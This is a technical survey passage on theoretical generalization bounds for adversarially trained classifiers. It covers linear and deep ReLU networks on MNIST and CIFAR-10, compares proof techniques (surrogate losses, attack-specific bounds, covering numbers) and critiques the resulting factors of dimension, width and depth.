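Centring means subtracting the mean pixel value from every image, separately for each colour. It doesn't change the distance between an image and its perturbed version, so ε√d stays the same. It does make the images shorter, because only the variance then counts towards their length. On CIFAR-10 this halves the length and so doubles the size of the perturbation relative to the image. Centring changes little on MNIST, where the digits are mostly black and the mean is small. It also changes the function class, because the networks in these theorems have no intercepts, so a network on centred images is not in general equivalent to one with the same norms on raw images. Dividing all pixels by a common constant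 rescales ε along with the images, so the relative size of the perturbation doesn't change.

For linear classifiers whose weights have Euclidean norm at most W, these ratios limit how much the attack can raise complexity. The ordinary complexity is at least W/√(2n) times the typical image length, and the attack adds at most εW√d/(2√n). So the attack raises the complexity of the margins by at most 4% on raw CIFAR-10 images and 9% on centred ones. On MNIST, the limits are 63% for raw images and 69% for centred ones.

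Measured generalization gaps are much larger on CIFAR-10, where the perturbation term ε√d is small, than on MNIST, where it is comparable in length to the image itself. This doesn't contradict any theorem, because the bounds also contain the product of spectral norms and the margin, which differ between the two networks. But ε√d alone cannot explain the difference between the datasets. Euclidean length also doesn't capture the fact that most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 leaves them on the same side of 0.5.

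In this ratio, both ε√d and the image length contain a factor √d, which cancels, leaving ε divided by the root-mean-square pixel value. For CIFAR-10 this is 0.0314/0.536, again about 6%. Doubling the height and width of an image while keeping its pixel values doubles the length of both the perturbation and the image. The ordinary bounds have no explicit dependence on dimension because the length B already includes it. An explicit √d makes a difference only if the Euclidean length of the inputs stays fixed while d grows.

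### MNIST at three resolutions

Yin and colleagues ran an experiment under exactly that condition. They used the original MNIST images and made a smaller and a larger version of each. They made the smaller version (d = 196) by replacing every 2 × 2 block of pixels with one pixel, whose value is the square root of the sum of their squared values. They made the larger version (d = 3,136) by replacing every pixel of value a with a 2 × 2 block of pixels of value a/2. Both operations preserve the Euclidean length of each image.

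Yin and colleagues then trained ten-class linear classifiers adversarially on 1,000 randomly chosen training images, a small number that makes the gap easier to see. Because the classifiers are linear, the attack can compute the worst perturbation exactly instead of searching for it. The robust generalization gap grew with the dimension, as the theory predicts. They show the size of the effect only in a plot.

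The larger images contain no new information, however. Apart from details of the optimisation, robust training on them at radius ε is the same problem as robust training on the original images at radius 2ε. Suppose a classifier for the original images gives weight w to a pixel with value a. In the enlarged images, that pixel becomes four copies with value a/2, and a weight of w/2 on each copy produces the same score, since 4 × (w/2) × (a/2) = wa. This doubles the classifier's ℓ1 norm, and no other way of dividing the weight among the copies gives the same score with a smaller norm. The ℓ∞ attack therefore reduces each margin by twice as much.

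The comparison between 784 and 3,136 dimensions therefore measures the effect of doubling the radius. It supports the theory insofar as ε and √d enter the bound only through their product, but it is not separate evidence about the effect of dimension. The comparison between 196 and 784 dimensions is harder to interpret, because merging four pixels into one discards detail, so the images differ in content as well as dimension.

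## Why do the standard proofs fail once an adversary is added?

The √d lower bound limits how good an upper bound for deep networks could be, but it does not provide one. Both standard proofs fail under the natural adaptation, which replaces every training input with its attacked version. Each proof compares two networks on the same input, but two different networks generally have different worst-case inputs.

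Linear classifiers avoid this difficulty because the margin they lose to an adversary has a simple formula. A network with even one hidden layer has no such formula, and finding its worst input means maximizing a function that may have many local maxima.

### A small change of weights can move the worst input a long way

Take a made-up network with a single number x as its input, two hidden units and two classes:

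$$f(x)=\begin{pmatrix}0&5\\a&6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\phi(x)\\\phi(-x)\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the clean input is 0, the perturbation radius is 1, and the first class is correct. The margin is −ax for positive x and −|x| for negative x, so the worst input is always 1 or −1.

If a = 1.01, the worst input is 1, the hidden units output (1, 0), the scores are (0, 1.01) and the robust margin is −1.01. If a = 0.99, the worst input is −1, the hidden units output (0, 1), the scores are (5, 6) and the robust margin is −1. Changing one weight in the last layer by 0.02 moves the worst input from one end of its range to the other, which completely changes the first layer's output even though that layer's weights stay the same.

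The covering proof of Bartlett and colleagues fails when an adversary can perturb the inputs. It replaces the first layer with an approximation that only has to give nearly the same outputs on the n training inputs, which stay fixed throughout the proof. Under attack, approximating the second layer can change which perturbed inputs are worst, and the first layer's approximation may be inaccurate on the new ones.

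Proofs that remove layers from the top fail for a related reason. Without an adversary, one can pull the last weight vector v out of the sum in the Rademacher complexity:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\langle v,\phi(g(x_i))\rangle=\Big\langle v,\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,\phi(g(x_i))\Big\rangle .$$

Here g stands for the layers below the last one. The right-hand side is at most ‖v‖ times the length of a vector that does not depend on v, so the proof can drop the last layer and continue with g. With an adversary, each term on the left becomes a minimum over x′ of ⟨v, φ(g(x′))⟩. The minimizing x′ depends on v, so the proof can no longer factor v out of the sum.

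### Noise in the weights also moves the attack

The PAC-Bayes proof of Neyshabur and colleagues adds noise u to the weights w and bounds how far the scores move at a fixed input. Write δ_w(x) for the perturbation that the adversary chooses against the network with weights w. As Xiao and colleagues explain, the direct extension to attacks has to bound

$$\big\|f_{w+u}(x+\delta_{w+u}(x))-f_w(x+\delta_w(x))\big\| ,$$

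where the weights and the input change together. They suspect that no reasonable general bound on this quantity exists without extra assumptions.

The small network above confirms the suspicion for exact worst-case attacks. As a passes through 1, the scores jump by about 7.07 in Euclidean length, however small the change in a, so no fixed multiple of the noise size can bound the jump. The proof needs a bound on the change in scores that holds for every permitted input at once, so a single input close to a tie breaks it. Keeping the noise small enough to avoid the jump doesn't help much, because the divergence term ‖w‖²/(2σ²) grows without limit as σ shrinks.

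In the example, the robust margin moved by only 0.01 while the scores jumped. For this reason, Xiao and colleagues later built their proof on the margin. The earlier papers instead bounded a different loss, and their guarantees depend on whether that loss lies above or below the robust loss.

### Losses that lie above the robust loss

Suppose a surrogate loss is at least as large as the robust loss for every network and every example. Write U(f) for its average on new data and U_n(f) for its average on the training data. If a standard argument bounds the difference between the two, then with high probability

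$$\tilde R(f)\;\le\;U(f)\;\le\;U_n(f)+\text{complexity term}.$$

This guarantee covers robust test error, but the training loss on the right-hand side is the surrogate's, which may be much larger than the robust training loss.

Khim and Loh obtain such a surrogate by giving the adversary more freedom. Their tree transform unravels the network into a tree and allows a different perturbation of the input for each path from the input to the output. Consider one hidden layer, where w_j holds the incoming weights of unit j and v_j is its outgoing weight. Then

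$$\min_{x'}\sum_j v_j\,\phi(\langle w_j,x'\rangle)\;\ge\;\sum_j\min_{x'}v_j\,\phi(\langle w_j,x'\rangle).$$

The left-hand side is the true robust margin in a two-class problem, and the right-hand side is the margin after the tree transform. Each minimum on the right involves only one unit. Because the ReLU is nondecreasing, the adversary lowers a unit's input if v_j is positive and raises it if v_j is negative. An ℓ∞ attack shifts that input by ε‖w_j‖₁, as in the linear case. The layers are no longer coupled, except that the weights above a unit still determine the direction of the shift.

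Khim and Loh bound the adversarial risk of a network of any depth by bounding the risk of the transformed network, assuming the weight matrices have bounded norms. At ε = 0 their bound essentially reduces to the earlier standard bounds, and the attack adds a term that shrinks like 1/√n. The theorem applies only to binary classification and does not establish how much the transformed network's training loss exceeds the true robust training loss.

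That difference can be substantial. In the network above with a = 1, the true robust margin is −1, but the tree adversary can reach −2 by setting x to 1 for one hidden unit and to −1 for the other. The number of separate perturbations also grows quickly with depth. A network with four hidden layers of 500 units has 500⁴, or about 62 billion, paths through its hidden units for each input coordinate and class.

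### A semidefinite relaxation for one hidden layer

Yin and colleagues use a different surrogate for ReLU networks with one hidden layer under ℓ∞ attacks, based on a relaxation that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proposed for certified defences. Let g(x) be the score of some wrong class minus the score of the correct one, and let v be the same difference between their last-layer weight vectors. Then g(x) = ⟨v, φ(W₁x)⟩, and an attack of radius ε can raise g by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient of g.

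That gradient is W₁ᵀ diag(v) p, where diag(v) is the matrix with v on its diagonal and p is a vector of zeros and ones that records which hidden units are active. The ℓ1 norm of a vector is its largest inner product with a vector t of signs. Allowing every pattern p, whether or not any input produces it, gives

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} g(x')-g(x)\;\le\;\varepsilon\max_{p\in\{0,1\}^h,\;t\in\{-1,1\}^d} t^\top W_1^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,p .$$

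The maximum on the right runs over 2^{h+d} combinations of signs, too many to check. The semidefinite relaxation replaces each sign with a unit vector and each product of signs with an inner product. The resulting problem is solvable in polynomial time, and its value is at least the original maximum.

The right-hand side does not depend on the input x, which avoids the obstacle. Yin and colleagues combine the relaxed values for all classes into one number D, which depends only on the weights, and define their surrogate as the ramp loss of M(f(x), y) − εD. In this surrogate, the attack lowers all of a given network's margins by the same amount, as it does for a linear classifier. The proof evaluates the network only at clean inputs, so it can use the standard bound of Bartlett and colleagues and add a term for εD.

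Let ‖W₁‖₂ ≤ β₁ and ‖W₂‖₂ ≤ β₂, let b₁ limit the sum of the absolute values of all entries of W₁, and let b₂ limit ‖W₂ᵀ‖₂,₁. For inputs no longer than B, the theorem has the following form, where Õ also absorbs a term that shrinks faster than 1/√n. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all such networks,

$$\begin{aligned}\Pr[\text{some }x'\text{ in the ball is misclassified}]\;\le\;&\frac1n\#\{i:M(f(x_i),y_i)\le\gamma+\varepsilon D\}+\frac{2\varepsilon b_1b_2}{\gamma\sqrt n}\\&+\tilde O\Bigg(\frac{B\beta_1\beta_2}{\gamma\sqrt n}\Big[\Big(\frac{b_1}{\beta_1}\Big)^{2/3}+\Big(\frac{b_2}{\beta_2}\Big)^{2/3}\Big]^{3/2}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\Bigg).\end{aligned}$$

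The left-hand side is the true robust test error, and the input dimension d appears explicitly only inside logarithms. But as with linear classifiers, the ℓ1 limit can itself depend on d. Suppose 500 hidden units each have a weight vector of Euclidean length 1, spread evenly over the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. Then b₁ is about 27,700. With ten output vectors of length 1, b₂ = 10, and with ε = 8/255 and n = 50,000, the term 2εb₁b₂/(γ√n) is about 78/γ. This term alone makes the bound vacuous unless γ exceeds 78.

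Yin and colleagues regard their surrogate and the tree transform as not directly comparable, and each is tighter in some small cases. In the two-unit network with a = 1, the maximum over p and t is 1, which gives the exact robust margin of −1, whereas the tree transform gave −2. But if a hidden unit's input is −10 and the attack can shift it by at most 1, the unit stays inactive and the tree transform subtracts nothing from the margin for it. The relaxation does not depend on x, so it counts the unit as if it might be active. The surrogate's bigger limitation is that the theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer.

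### Bounds for one named attack

Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, keep deep networks and give up the exact worst case. They bound the loss under three specific attack algorithms, of which the fast gradient method (FGM) is the simplest. FGM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and takes a single step of length ε along it:

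$$\delta_w(x)=\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x\ell(f_w(x),y)}{\|\nabla_x\ell(f_w(x),y)\|_2}.$$

Because this is an explicit formula, one can ask how far the perturbation moves when the weights change.

The theorem has several conditions. The activation function must be zero at zero, and both it and its derivative must have slope at most 1. Tanh and ELU, a smoothed relative of the ReLU, qualify, but the ReLU does not, because its derivative jumps at zero. The loss and its first derivative must also have slope at most 1. The spectral norm of every layer must lie within a factor M of the geometric mean over all layers. Finally, for some κ > 0,

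$$\|\nabla_x\ell(f_w(x),y)\|_2\ge\kappa$$

for every network in the class, every label y, and every x within distance ε of any input that the data distribution can produce.

Write A₀(f) for the probability that the network misclassifies a new input after the FGM attack, and Â_γ(f) for the fraction of attacked training inputs with margin at most γ. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every network in the class,

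$$A_0(f)\le\hat A_\gamma(f)+O\Bigg(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2L^2h\ln(Lh)\,\Phi_{\mathrm{fgm}}(f)+L\ln\frac{Ln\ln M}{\delta}}{\gamma^2n}}\Bigg),$$

$$\Phi_{\mathrm{fgm}}(f)=\Bigg\{\prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|_2\Bigg(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|_2\Big)\sum_{i=1}^L\prod_{j=1}^i\|W_j\|_2\Bigg)\Bigg\}^2\sum_{i=1}^L\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}.$$

The formula becomes easier to read with the abbreviation

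$$K=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^L\|W_i\|_2\Big)\sum_{i=1}^L\prod_{j=1}^i\|W_j\|_2 ,$$

which is an upper bound on how fast the input gradient of the loss can change as the input moves. Then Φ_fgm(f) = (1 + εK/κ)² Φ(f), where Φ is the spectral complexity from the theorem of Neyshabur and colleagues. Apart from the change from B to B + ε and the logarithmic term, the attack multiplies the standard bound by 1 + εK/κ.

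### Where κ comes from, and why the bound diverges without it

The proof splits the movement of the scores into two parts:

$$\big\|f_{w+u}(x+\delta_{w+u})-f_w(x+\delta_{w+u})\big\|+\big\|f_w(x+\delta_{w+u})-f_w(x+\delta_w)\big\| .$$

The first part compares two networks on the same input, so the inequality of Neyshabur and colleagues applies with B + ε in place of B. The second compares one network on two inputs and is at most the product of the spectral norms times ‖δ_{w+u} − δ_w‖. Whether the proof works therefore depends on how much the noise changes the attack.

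Smoothness guarantees that a little noise changes the gradient only a little. But FGM rescales the gradient to length ε, and rescaling can magnify a tiny difference. The vectors (0.001, 0) and (−0.001, 0) are only 0.002 apart, yet after rescaling they point in opposite directions and are 2ε apart. Farnia and colleagues prove that, if the longer of two vectors z₁ and z₂ has length at least κ,

$$\Big\|\frac{\varepsilon z_1}{\|z_1\|}-\frac{\varepsilon z_2}{\|z_2\|}\Big\|\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{\kappa}\|z_1-z_2\| .$$

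This inequality brings 1/κ into the theorem. With the weights, ε and n fixed, εK/κ grows without limit as κ goes to 0, and so does the bound. Xiao and colleagues also note that the bound is infinite without the assumption.

The multiplier 1 + εK/κ is sizeable even for the largest possible κ. The gradient's length is at most the product of the spectral norms, so κ is too, and εK/κ is at least ε times the sum in the definition of K. For example, with five layers of spectral norm 1, K = 5 and κ is at most 1. At ε = 2.44, the Euclidean radius that Farnia and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, the multiplier is about 13 for κ = 1, 123 for κ = 0.1 and 1,221 for κ = 0.01.

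κ should be small after successful training. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the gradient of the loss equals the gradient of the margin multiplied by the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class. If the network assigns 99.9% probability to the right class, that factor is 0.001. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of the right class, which also shrinks the gradient.

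Farnia and colleagues defend the assumption with a plot of gradient lengths for AlexNet, trained on CIFAR-10 with a cap on its layers' spectral norms. They say the lengths are well distributed and suggest that the assumption holds for such networks. The plot is weak evidence because it covers only gradients at the training images, while the theorem requires the lower bound throughout the ball around every possible image.

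They also note that the adversarial part of the bound vanishes when the spectral norms are small enough. The multiplier does vanish if κ is close to its largest possible value. But the scores shrink along with the norms, so γ must shrink too, and the rest of the bound does not vanish.

Gao and Wang (2021) applied covering numbers to the fast gradient sign method, the version of FGM for ℓ∞ attacks. According to Xiao and colleagues, Gao and Wang's assumptions and bound resemble those of Farnia and colleagues. The bound covers a single-step attack and does not limit the loss under any stronger attack.

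### Two stronger attacks

The projected gradient method (PGM) is a version of PGD that takes r steps of size α. Wasserstein risk minimisation (WRM) limits the perturbation δ with a penalty rather than a fixed radius. It maximises the loss minus (λ/2)‖δ‖², so a larger λ keeps δ smaller. The following factors, written in terms of K, multiply the standard bound.

| Attack | Extra factor in the bound | Main condition |
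|---|---|---|
| FGM | 1 + εK/κ | gradient at least κ |
| PGM | 1 + (αK/κ)(1 − qʳ)/(1 − q), with q = 2αK/κ | gradient at least κ |
| WRM | λ/(λ − K) | K ≤ (1 − τ)λ for some τ between 0 and 1 |

Each PGM step starts where the previous one ended, so differences between two attacks can build up. As the number of steps r increases, the extra factor stays bounded if q is below 1 but grows exponentially if q is above 1. Farnia and colleagues ran 15 steps with a step size of 2ε/15, or about 0.33. For the same five layers of norm 1 and κ = 1, this makes q about 3.25 and the extra factor about 35 million.

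The WRM factor does not contain κ. When λ exceeds K, the penalised loss has a single peak, which moves gradually as the weights change. The drawback is that WRM perturbations must be short. Their length is at most the product of the spectral norms divided by λ. For the same five layers, this maximum is below 0.2, less than a twelfth of the radius used for FGM and PGM. The WRM bound contains B plus this maximum length instead of B + ε.

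### Can a surrogate bound the robust gap?

Yin and colleagues describe the setting of Farnia and colleagues as weaker than their own, because the learner knows which algorithm the adversary will use. In general, the loss under one particular attack lies below the robust loss at the same radius. Write A(f) for the average loss under the attack on new data. A theorem that limits A(f) from above cannot limit the robust risk R̃(f), which may be larger. If its complexity term bounds the gap for the attack's own loss, then all it implies for the robust gap is

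$$\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)\le\big(\tilde R(f)-A(f)\big)+\text{complexity term}.$$

The bracketed term measures how much additional error on new data the attack fails to find, and the theorem does not bound it. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, this term is at least 4.2 percentage points for the seven-step attack, because the twenty-step attack lowered accuracy by 4.2 points more than the seven-step attack did.

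Xiao and colleagues object that a bound for a single attack gives only a limited guarantee of robustness, and they are right. They also set aside the earlier Rademacher results for deep networks because these concern surrogate losses instead of the adversarial loss. If this means that no surrogate result can bound the robust generalization gap, it goes too far. For a surrogate that lies above the robust loss,

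$$\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)\le\big(U_n(f)-\tilde R_n(f)\big)+\text{complexity term}.$$

Here the bracket contains only training losses. We can compute U_n(f), and any attack on the training set gives a lower bound on R̃_n(f), so we can compute an upper bound on the right-hand side.

Suppose the surrogate training loss is 30%, PGD succeeds on 10% of the training images, and the complexity term is 5 points. Then the robust test error is at most 35%, and with the error rate as the loss, the robust gap is at most 25 points. More data would shrink only the 5 points. The other 20 come from the loose surrogate and the weak attack, so the objection does hold against any claim that such a bound explains the large gap.

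## How do covering numbers bound the robust loss of a deep network?

A small change in the weights can send the worst input to the other side of the perturbation ball, but the worst loss itself changes only a little. For any two functions g₁ and g₂ on the same set,

$$\Big|\max_{x'}g_1(x')-\max_{x'}g_2(x')\Big|\;\le\;\max_{x'}\big|g_1(x')-g_2(x')\big| .$$

The two maxima on the left side may occur at different inputs, while the right side compares both functions at the same input. So if one network approximates another everywhere in the ball, their robust losses are also close. Since 2022, three papers have used this fact to bound the robust loss of deep networks without a surrogate. They differ in how they count the networks needed to approximate a whole class at every input the adversary might choose.

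### Turning the adversary into extra training data

Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, replace the perturbation ball with a finite grid, so that each training example becomes many examples, one for each grid point. They then apply the standard covering bounds for ordinary training data to this enlarged set.

The grid must be fine enough to approximate the robust losses to within τ. Suppose that moving a perturbation by a distance t changes the loss by at most Gt, for every network in the class and every example. If the grid has a point within τ/(2G) of every perturbation, searching only the grid underestimates a network's worst loss by at most τ/2. Now suppose that every network in the class has a counterpart in a list of networks, and that their losses differ by at most τ/2 at every grid point of every example. The counterpart's worst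 loss on the grid is then within τ of the original network's robust loss.

The counterpart must be close at every grid point, not just on average, because the adversary picks the worst one. For many function classes, the logarithm of this stricter covering number grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. This slow growth is essential because a grid for an ℓ∞ ball needs about (6εG/τ)^d points. With just two values per coordinate, a single CIFAR-10 image would have 2^3,072 grid points, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 2,130. The generalization bound contains the square root of this logarithm, and that square root is of order √d.

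For linear classifiers whose weight matrix has Frobenius norm at most M, the main term of the resulting bound under an ℓ∞ attack is, up to logarithms,

$$\frac{M\,(B+\varepsilon\sqrt d)\,\sqrt d}{\gamma\sqrt n}.$$

The √d inside the bracket converts ℓ∞ length to Euclidean length, and it disappears if the attack is Euclidean. The √d outside comes from the number of grid points, so it remains even for a Euclidean attack. Yin and colleagues' upper bound for linear classifiers has no such factor, so the outer √d comes from the method rather than the problem. It makes the bound about 55 times larger on CIFAR-10. But the bound of Mustafa and colleagues grows only logarithmically with the number of classes k, while the bound of Yin and colleagues has a factor of k^{3/2}.

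In a deep network, G contains the product of the layers' norms, and the logarithm of that product can grow in proportion to the number of layers, L. *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives √(Ld) as the total factor that the method adds to the bound for deep networks, which is about 124 for five layers and CIFAR-10 images.

The method works for any model with a suitable standard covering bound, and the attack need not add a small vector to the input. For example, rotating an image can change single pixels by their full range, so the change does not fit into a small ℓ∞ ball. But a rotation is described by one number, the angle, so the grid can be small. More generally, Mustafa and colleagues point out that if the perturbations lie in a set of dimension d′, the factor from the grid falls from √d to √d′.

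### One input for two networks

The proof by Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* does not need a grid. Their first version dates from 2022, and they too present their result as the first of its kind for deep networks. The proof starts by finding one input at which to compare two networks.

Let g₁ and g₂ be the losses of the two networks on one training example, as functions of the input, and let x₁ and x₂ be their worst inputs in the ball. Suppose that the first network has the larger robust loss. Since x₂ is the worst input for the second network, g₂(x₁) cannot exceed g₂(x₂). Hence

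$$0\;\le\;g_1(x_1)-g_2(x_2)\;\le\;g_1(x_1)-g_2(x_1).$$

The right-hand side compares the two networks at the single input x₁. If the second network has the larger robust loss, the same argument works with x₂. Xiao and colleagues call the chosen point the intermediate adversarial example. It is the worst input of whichever network has the larger robust loss, not a point between the two worst inputs. The argument requires only that both maxima exist, which they do if the loss is continuous and the perturbation set is closed and bounded.

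In the two-unit network from the previous section, lowering a from 1.01 to 0.99 moved the worst input from 1 to −1 but the robust margin only from −1.01 to −1. The network with a = 1.01 has the larger loss, so the intermediate adversarial example is its worst input, 1, where the other network has margin −0.99. The robust margins differ by 0.01, which is less than the 0.02 difference between the two networks' margins at this common input. That 0.02 equals the change in the weight and doesn't depend on how far the worst input moved.

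In one dimension, the lemma is enough to bound the covering number. For f(x) = wx with |w| ≤ M and one training input with |x| = B, changing w by t changes the output by at most tB, so about MB/τ evenly spaced values of w approximate the whole class to within τ. Under attack, the intermediate adversarial example has absolute value at most B + ε, so the count rises to about M(B + ε)/τ. With M = 1, B = 10, ε = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the count rises from about 100 to 105.

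### Replacing the layers one at a time

Deep networks pose a second difficulty because the intermediate adversarial example depends on all the weights of both networks, so it is not yet determined when the proof approximates the lower layers. Xiao and colleagues therefore approximate the weight matrices themselves, without reference to any input.

Limit the Frobenius norm of layer j to M_j. For each layer, make a finite list of matrices such that every permitted W_j lies within Frobenius distance η_j of some V_j on the list. Now turn the network f into its approximation f^c by replacing W₁ with V₁, then W₂ with V₂, and so on. Each step changes one layer, and its effect on the output has three parts:

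- the layers below, already replaced, pass on a vector of length at most B̃M₁⋯M_{j−1}, where B̃ is the length of the longest attacked input;
- layer j turns this into an error of at most η_j times that length;
- the layers above, not yet replaced, stretch the error by at most M_{j+1}⋯M_L.

Adding the L steps gives, for every input x no longer than B̃,

$$\|f(x)-f^c(x)\|\;\le\;\tilde B\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L}M_i\Big)\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{\eta_j}{M_j}.$$

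The inequality closely resembles the one Neyshabur and colleagues use for random noise in the weights. It holds for all permitted inputs, so it also holds at the intermediate adversarial example. For instance, a relative error of 1% in each of five layers moves the scores by at most 5% of B̃ times the product of the norms.

The logarithm of the covering number for the robust losses is therefore at most the sum of the logarithms of the lists' lengths. This is the layer-wise induction lemma. The lists are long, however, because a layer with h_j outputs and h_{j−1} inputs has h_jh_{j−1} weights, and covering a ball in that many dimensions takes up to (3M_j/η_j)^{h_jh_{j−1}} matrices. With 500 inputs and 500 outputs, the exponent is 250,000.

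Dudley's entropy integral turns the count into a bound. For the ramp loss with k classes and an attack in the ℓ_p norm, the adversarial Rademacher complexity is at most

$$\frac{48}{\gamma\sqrt n}\,\max\{1,d^{\frac12-\frac1p}\}\,(B_p+\varepsilon)\,\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{L}h_jh_{j-1}\ln(3L)}\;\prod_{j=1}^{L}M_j ,$$

where B_p is the largest ℓ_p norm of a training input. For a loss of slope at most 1 and p ≤ 2, Xiao and colleagues shorten this to

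$$O\!\left(\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{L\ln L}\,\prod_{j=1}^{L}M_j}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

The width h in this formula is the largest dimension in the network, including the input. For a CIFAR-10 network it is at least 3,072, even if all hidden layers are much narrower. So the formula depends on the input dimension even under a Euclidean attack.

For an ℓ∞ attack, the bound has a factor of √d that multiplies B_∞ + ε, not just ε. In effect, this treats every image as if all its pixels had the maximum value. Measuring images by Euclidean length instead gives B + ε√d, which is also valid in the proof and never larger. Xiao and colleagues also prove a version in which M_j limits the largest ℓ1 norm of any row of W_j. That version has no conversion factor for any attack norm, much as ℓ1 limits removed the √d for linear classifiers, but it still depends on the number of weights.

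### Factor by factor

The closest standard result, a bound by Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2018), limits the same norms. As Xiao and colleagues quote it, the ordinary complexity is at most of order B√L/(γ√n) times the product of the limits M_j.

Both bounds have the same product of Frobenius norms and the same 1/(γ√n). The adversary changes B to B + ε, which is unavoidable and usually small. The depth factor grows from √L to √(L ln L), and the width factor grows from 1 to h, which is by far the largest change. For L = 5 and h = 500, the depth and width changes together make the robust bound about 630 times larger.

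Golowich and colleagues avoid a dependence on width by removing layers from the top, but that technique fails when the worst input depends on the top layer. The extra h comes from counting matrices instead, and it doesn't establish whether the true complexity grows with width.

Xiao and colleagues compare their bound mainly with that of Bartlett and colleagues, whose sum of norm ratios lies between L^{3/2} and L^{3/2}h. The corresponding factor in their own bound is h√(L ln L), and they describe the dependence on depth and width as comparable. But they leave out of this comparison that their bound contains a product of Frobenius norms, where Bartlett's contains a product of spectral norms. A Frobenius norm can exceed the spectral norm by a factor of up to √h, and these factors multiply across the L layers.

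The made-up five-layer network from the first section has Frobenius norms five times its spectral norms. Bartlett's complexity term for this network was about 5.6 without constants, and the factor h√(L ln L)/√n is comparable, at about 6.3. Multiplying that factor by the product of Frobenius norms, 5⁵ = 3,125, gives nearly 20,000.

The proof uses only two properties of the Frobenius norm, namely that ‖Wz‖ is at most ‖W‖ times ‖z‖ and that a ball of matrices has a cover of the stated size in its own norm. The spectral norm has both properties, so the same argument gives a bound with the product of spectral norms and the same factor h√(L ln L), which brings the example back to about 6.3.

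Awasthi and colleagues had already bounded the robust loss of networks with one hidden layer, with a factor of √(h₁d), where h₁ is the number of hidden units. The new bound has the same factor but drops √(ln n), which is about 3.3 for n = 50,000 examples. Its main advance is that it also covers deeper networks.

### The distance to the lower bound

Xiao and colleagues also prove that for some activation function and some dataset, the complexity of the robust margins is at least a constant times

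$$\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\prod_{j=1}^{L}M_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

The construction uses the identity as the activation function and gives each layer above the first a single nonzero weight, M_j. The network then computes a linear function, so the lower bound for linear classifiers applies.

The upper bound is larger than the lower bound by a factor of h√(L ln L), or about 1,400 for L = 5 and h = 500. Both bounds depend on B + ε, the norms and n in the same way. The lower bound's construction uses only one unit per layer, so it could not show a dependence on width even if one exists. It also applies to a linear activation rather than the ReLU, though Yin and colleagues' lower bound for spectral norms does cover ReLU networks.

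### Why the standard list needs the training data

The factor h comes from approximating each matrix in every direction. Bartlett and colleagues avoid it because their approximations need to be accurate only on the training data. A single unit is enough to show how much this helps.

Let the unit compute ⟨w, x⟩ with ‖w‖₂ ≤ M. A list that approximates every such w to within η needs at least (M/η)^d vectors, so the logarithm of its size grows in proportion to d. Approximating only the n outputs takes just a few randomly chosen coordinates. Let X_j be the vector of coordinate j's values across the n training inputs, so that the vector of outputs is Σ w_jX_j. One can draw coordinate j with probability proportional to |w_j|‖X_j‖ and average the suitably scaled draws. After t draws, the expected squared error is at most M²‖X‖_F²/t, where X is the matrix of all training inputs. The number of draws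 needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on d, and the logarithm of the number of possible results grows only like t ln d.

The building blocks in this scheme contain the lengths ‖X_j‖, so a coordinate that is nearly zero throughout the training set, such as a corner pixel in MNIST, has little influence on them. An adversary can raise the values of those pixels, and then the approximation fails.

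### A list that serves all inputs

*Bridging the Gap* replaces this cover with a uniform cover, a list of matrices that must work for every set of inputs up to a given size. The aim is to make the cover independent of the data, as the adversarial setting requires, without going back to counting all the weights.

The paper's definition of a uniform cover lets the choice of matrix from the list depend on the inputs, but the later comparison of robust losses keeps the matrix fixed while the adversary selects the inputs. This is a gap in the argument as written. Applying the random draws to the matrix itself can close this gap for the norm that the theorem uses.

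Let b limit the sum of the absolute values of all entries of an h × h matrix W. Draw entry (i, j) with probability |W_ij|/b, and record a matrix that has b or −b in that position, with the sign of W_ij, and zeros elsewhere. With any remaining probability, record the zero matrix. The average V of t such draws has expected value W, and its expected squared Frobenius distance from W is at most b²/t. At least one possible outcome must do as well as the average, so there is a V with

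$$\|W-V\|_F\le\frac{b}{\sqrt t},\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \|(W-V)z\|\le\frac{b}{\sqrt t}\,\|z\|\quad\text{for every } z.$$

For example, for a unit with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and b = 1, ten draws give a root-mean-square error of about 0.25. There are at most (2h² + 1)^t possible averages, and the logarithm of this number is t ln(2h² + 1), so the width h now appears only inside the logarithm. V depends only on W, so the adversary may choose z after V is fixed.

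The proof can now follow the layer-by-layer replacement above, using spectral norms to bound how much each layer stretches its input. If V's spectral norm exceeds the allowed limit, a nearby matrix within the limit can replace it, which doubles the error. The number of draws needed for layer j is proportional to b_j²/η_j², so greater accuracy requires more draws. Dividing the total error among the layers to minimise the number of draws gives the same powers, 2/3 and 3/2, as in the ordinary bound.

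For ReLU networks and the ramp loss, the theorem of *Bridging the Gap* is as follows. Fix limits β_i on the spectral norms ‖W_i‖₂ and limits b_i on the sums of absolute entries. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)\;\le\;\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\tilde B\,\prod_{i=1}^{L}\beta_i}{\gamma\sqrt n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\frac{b_i}{\beta_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

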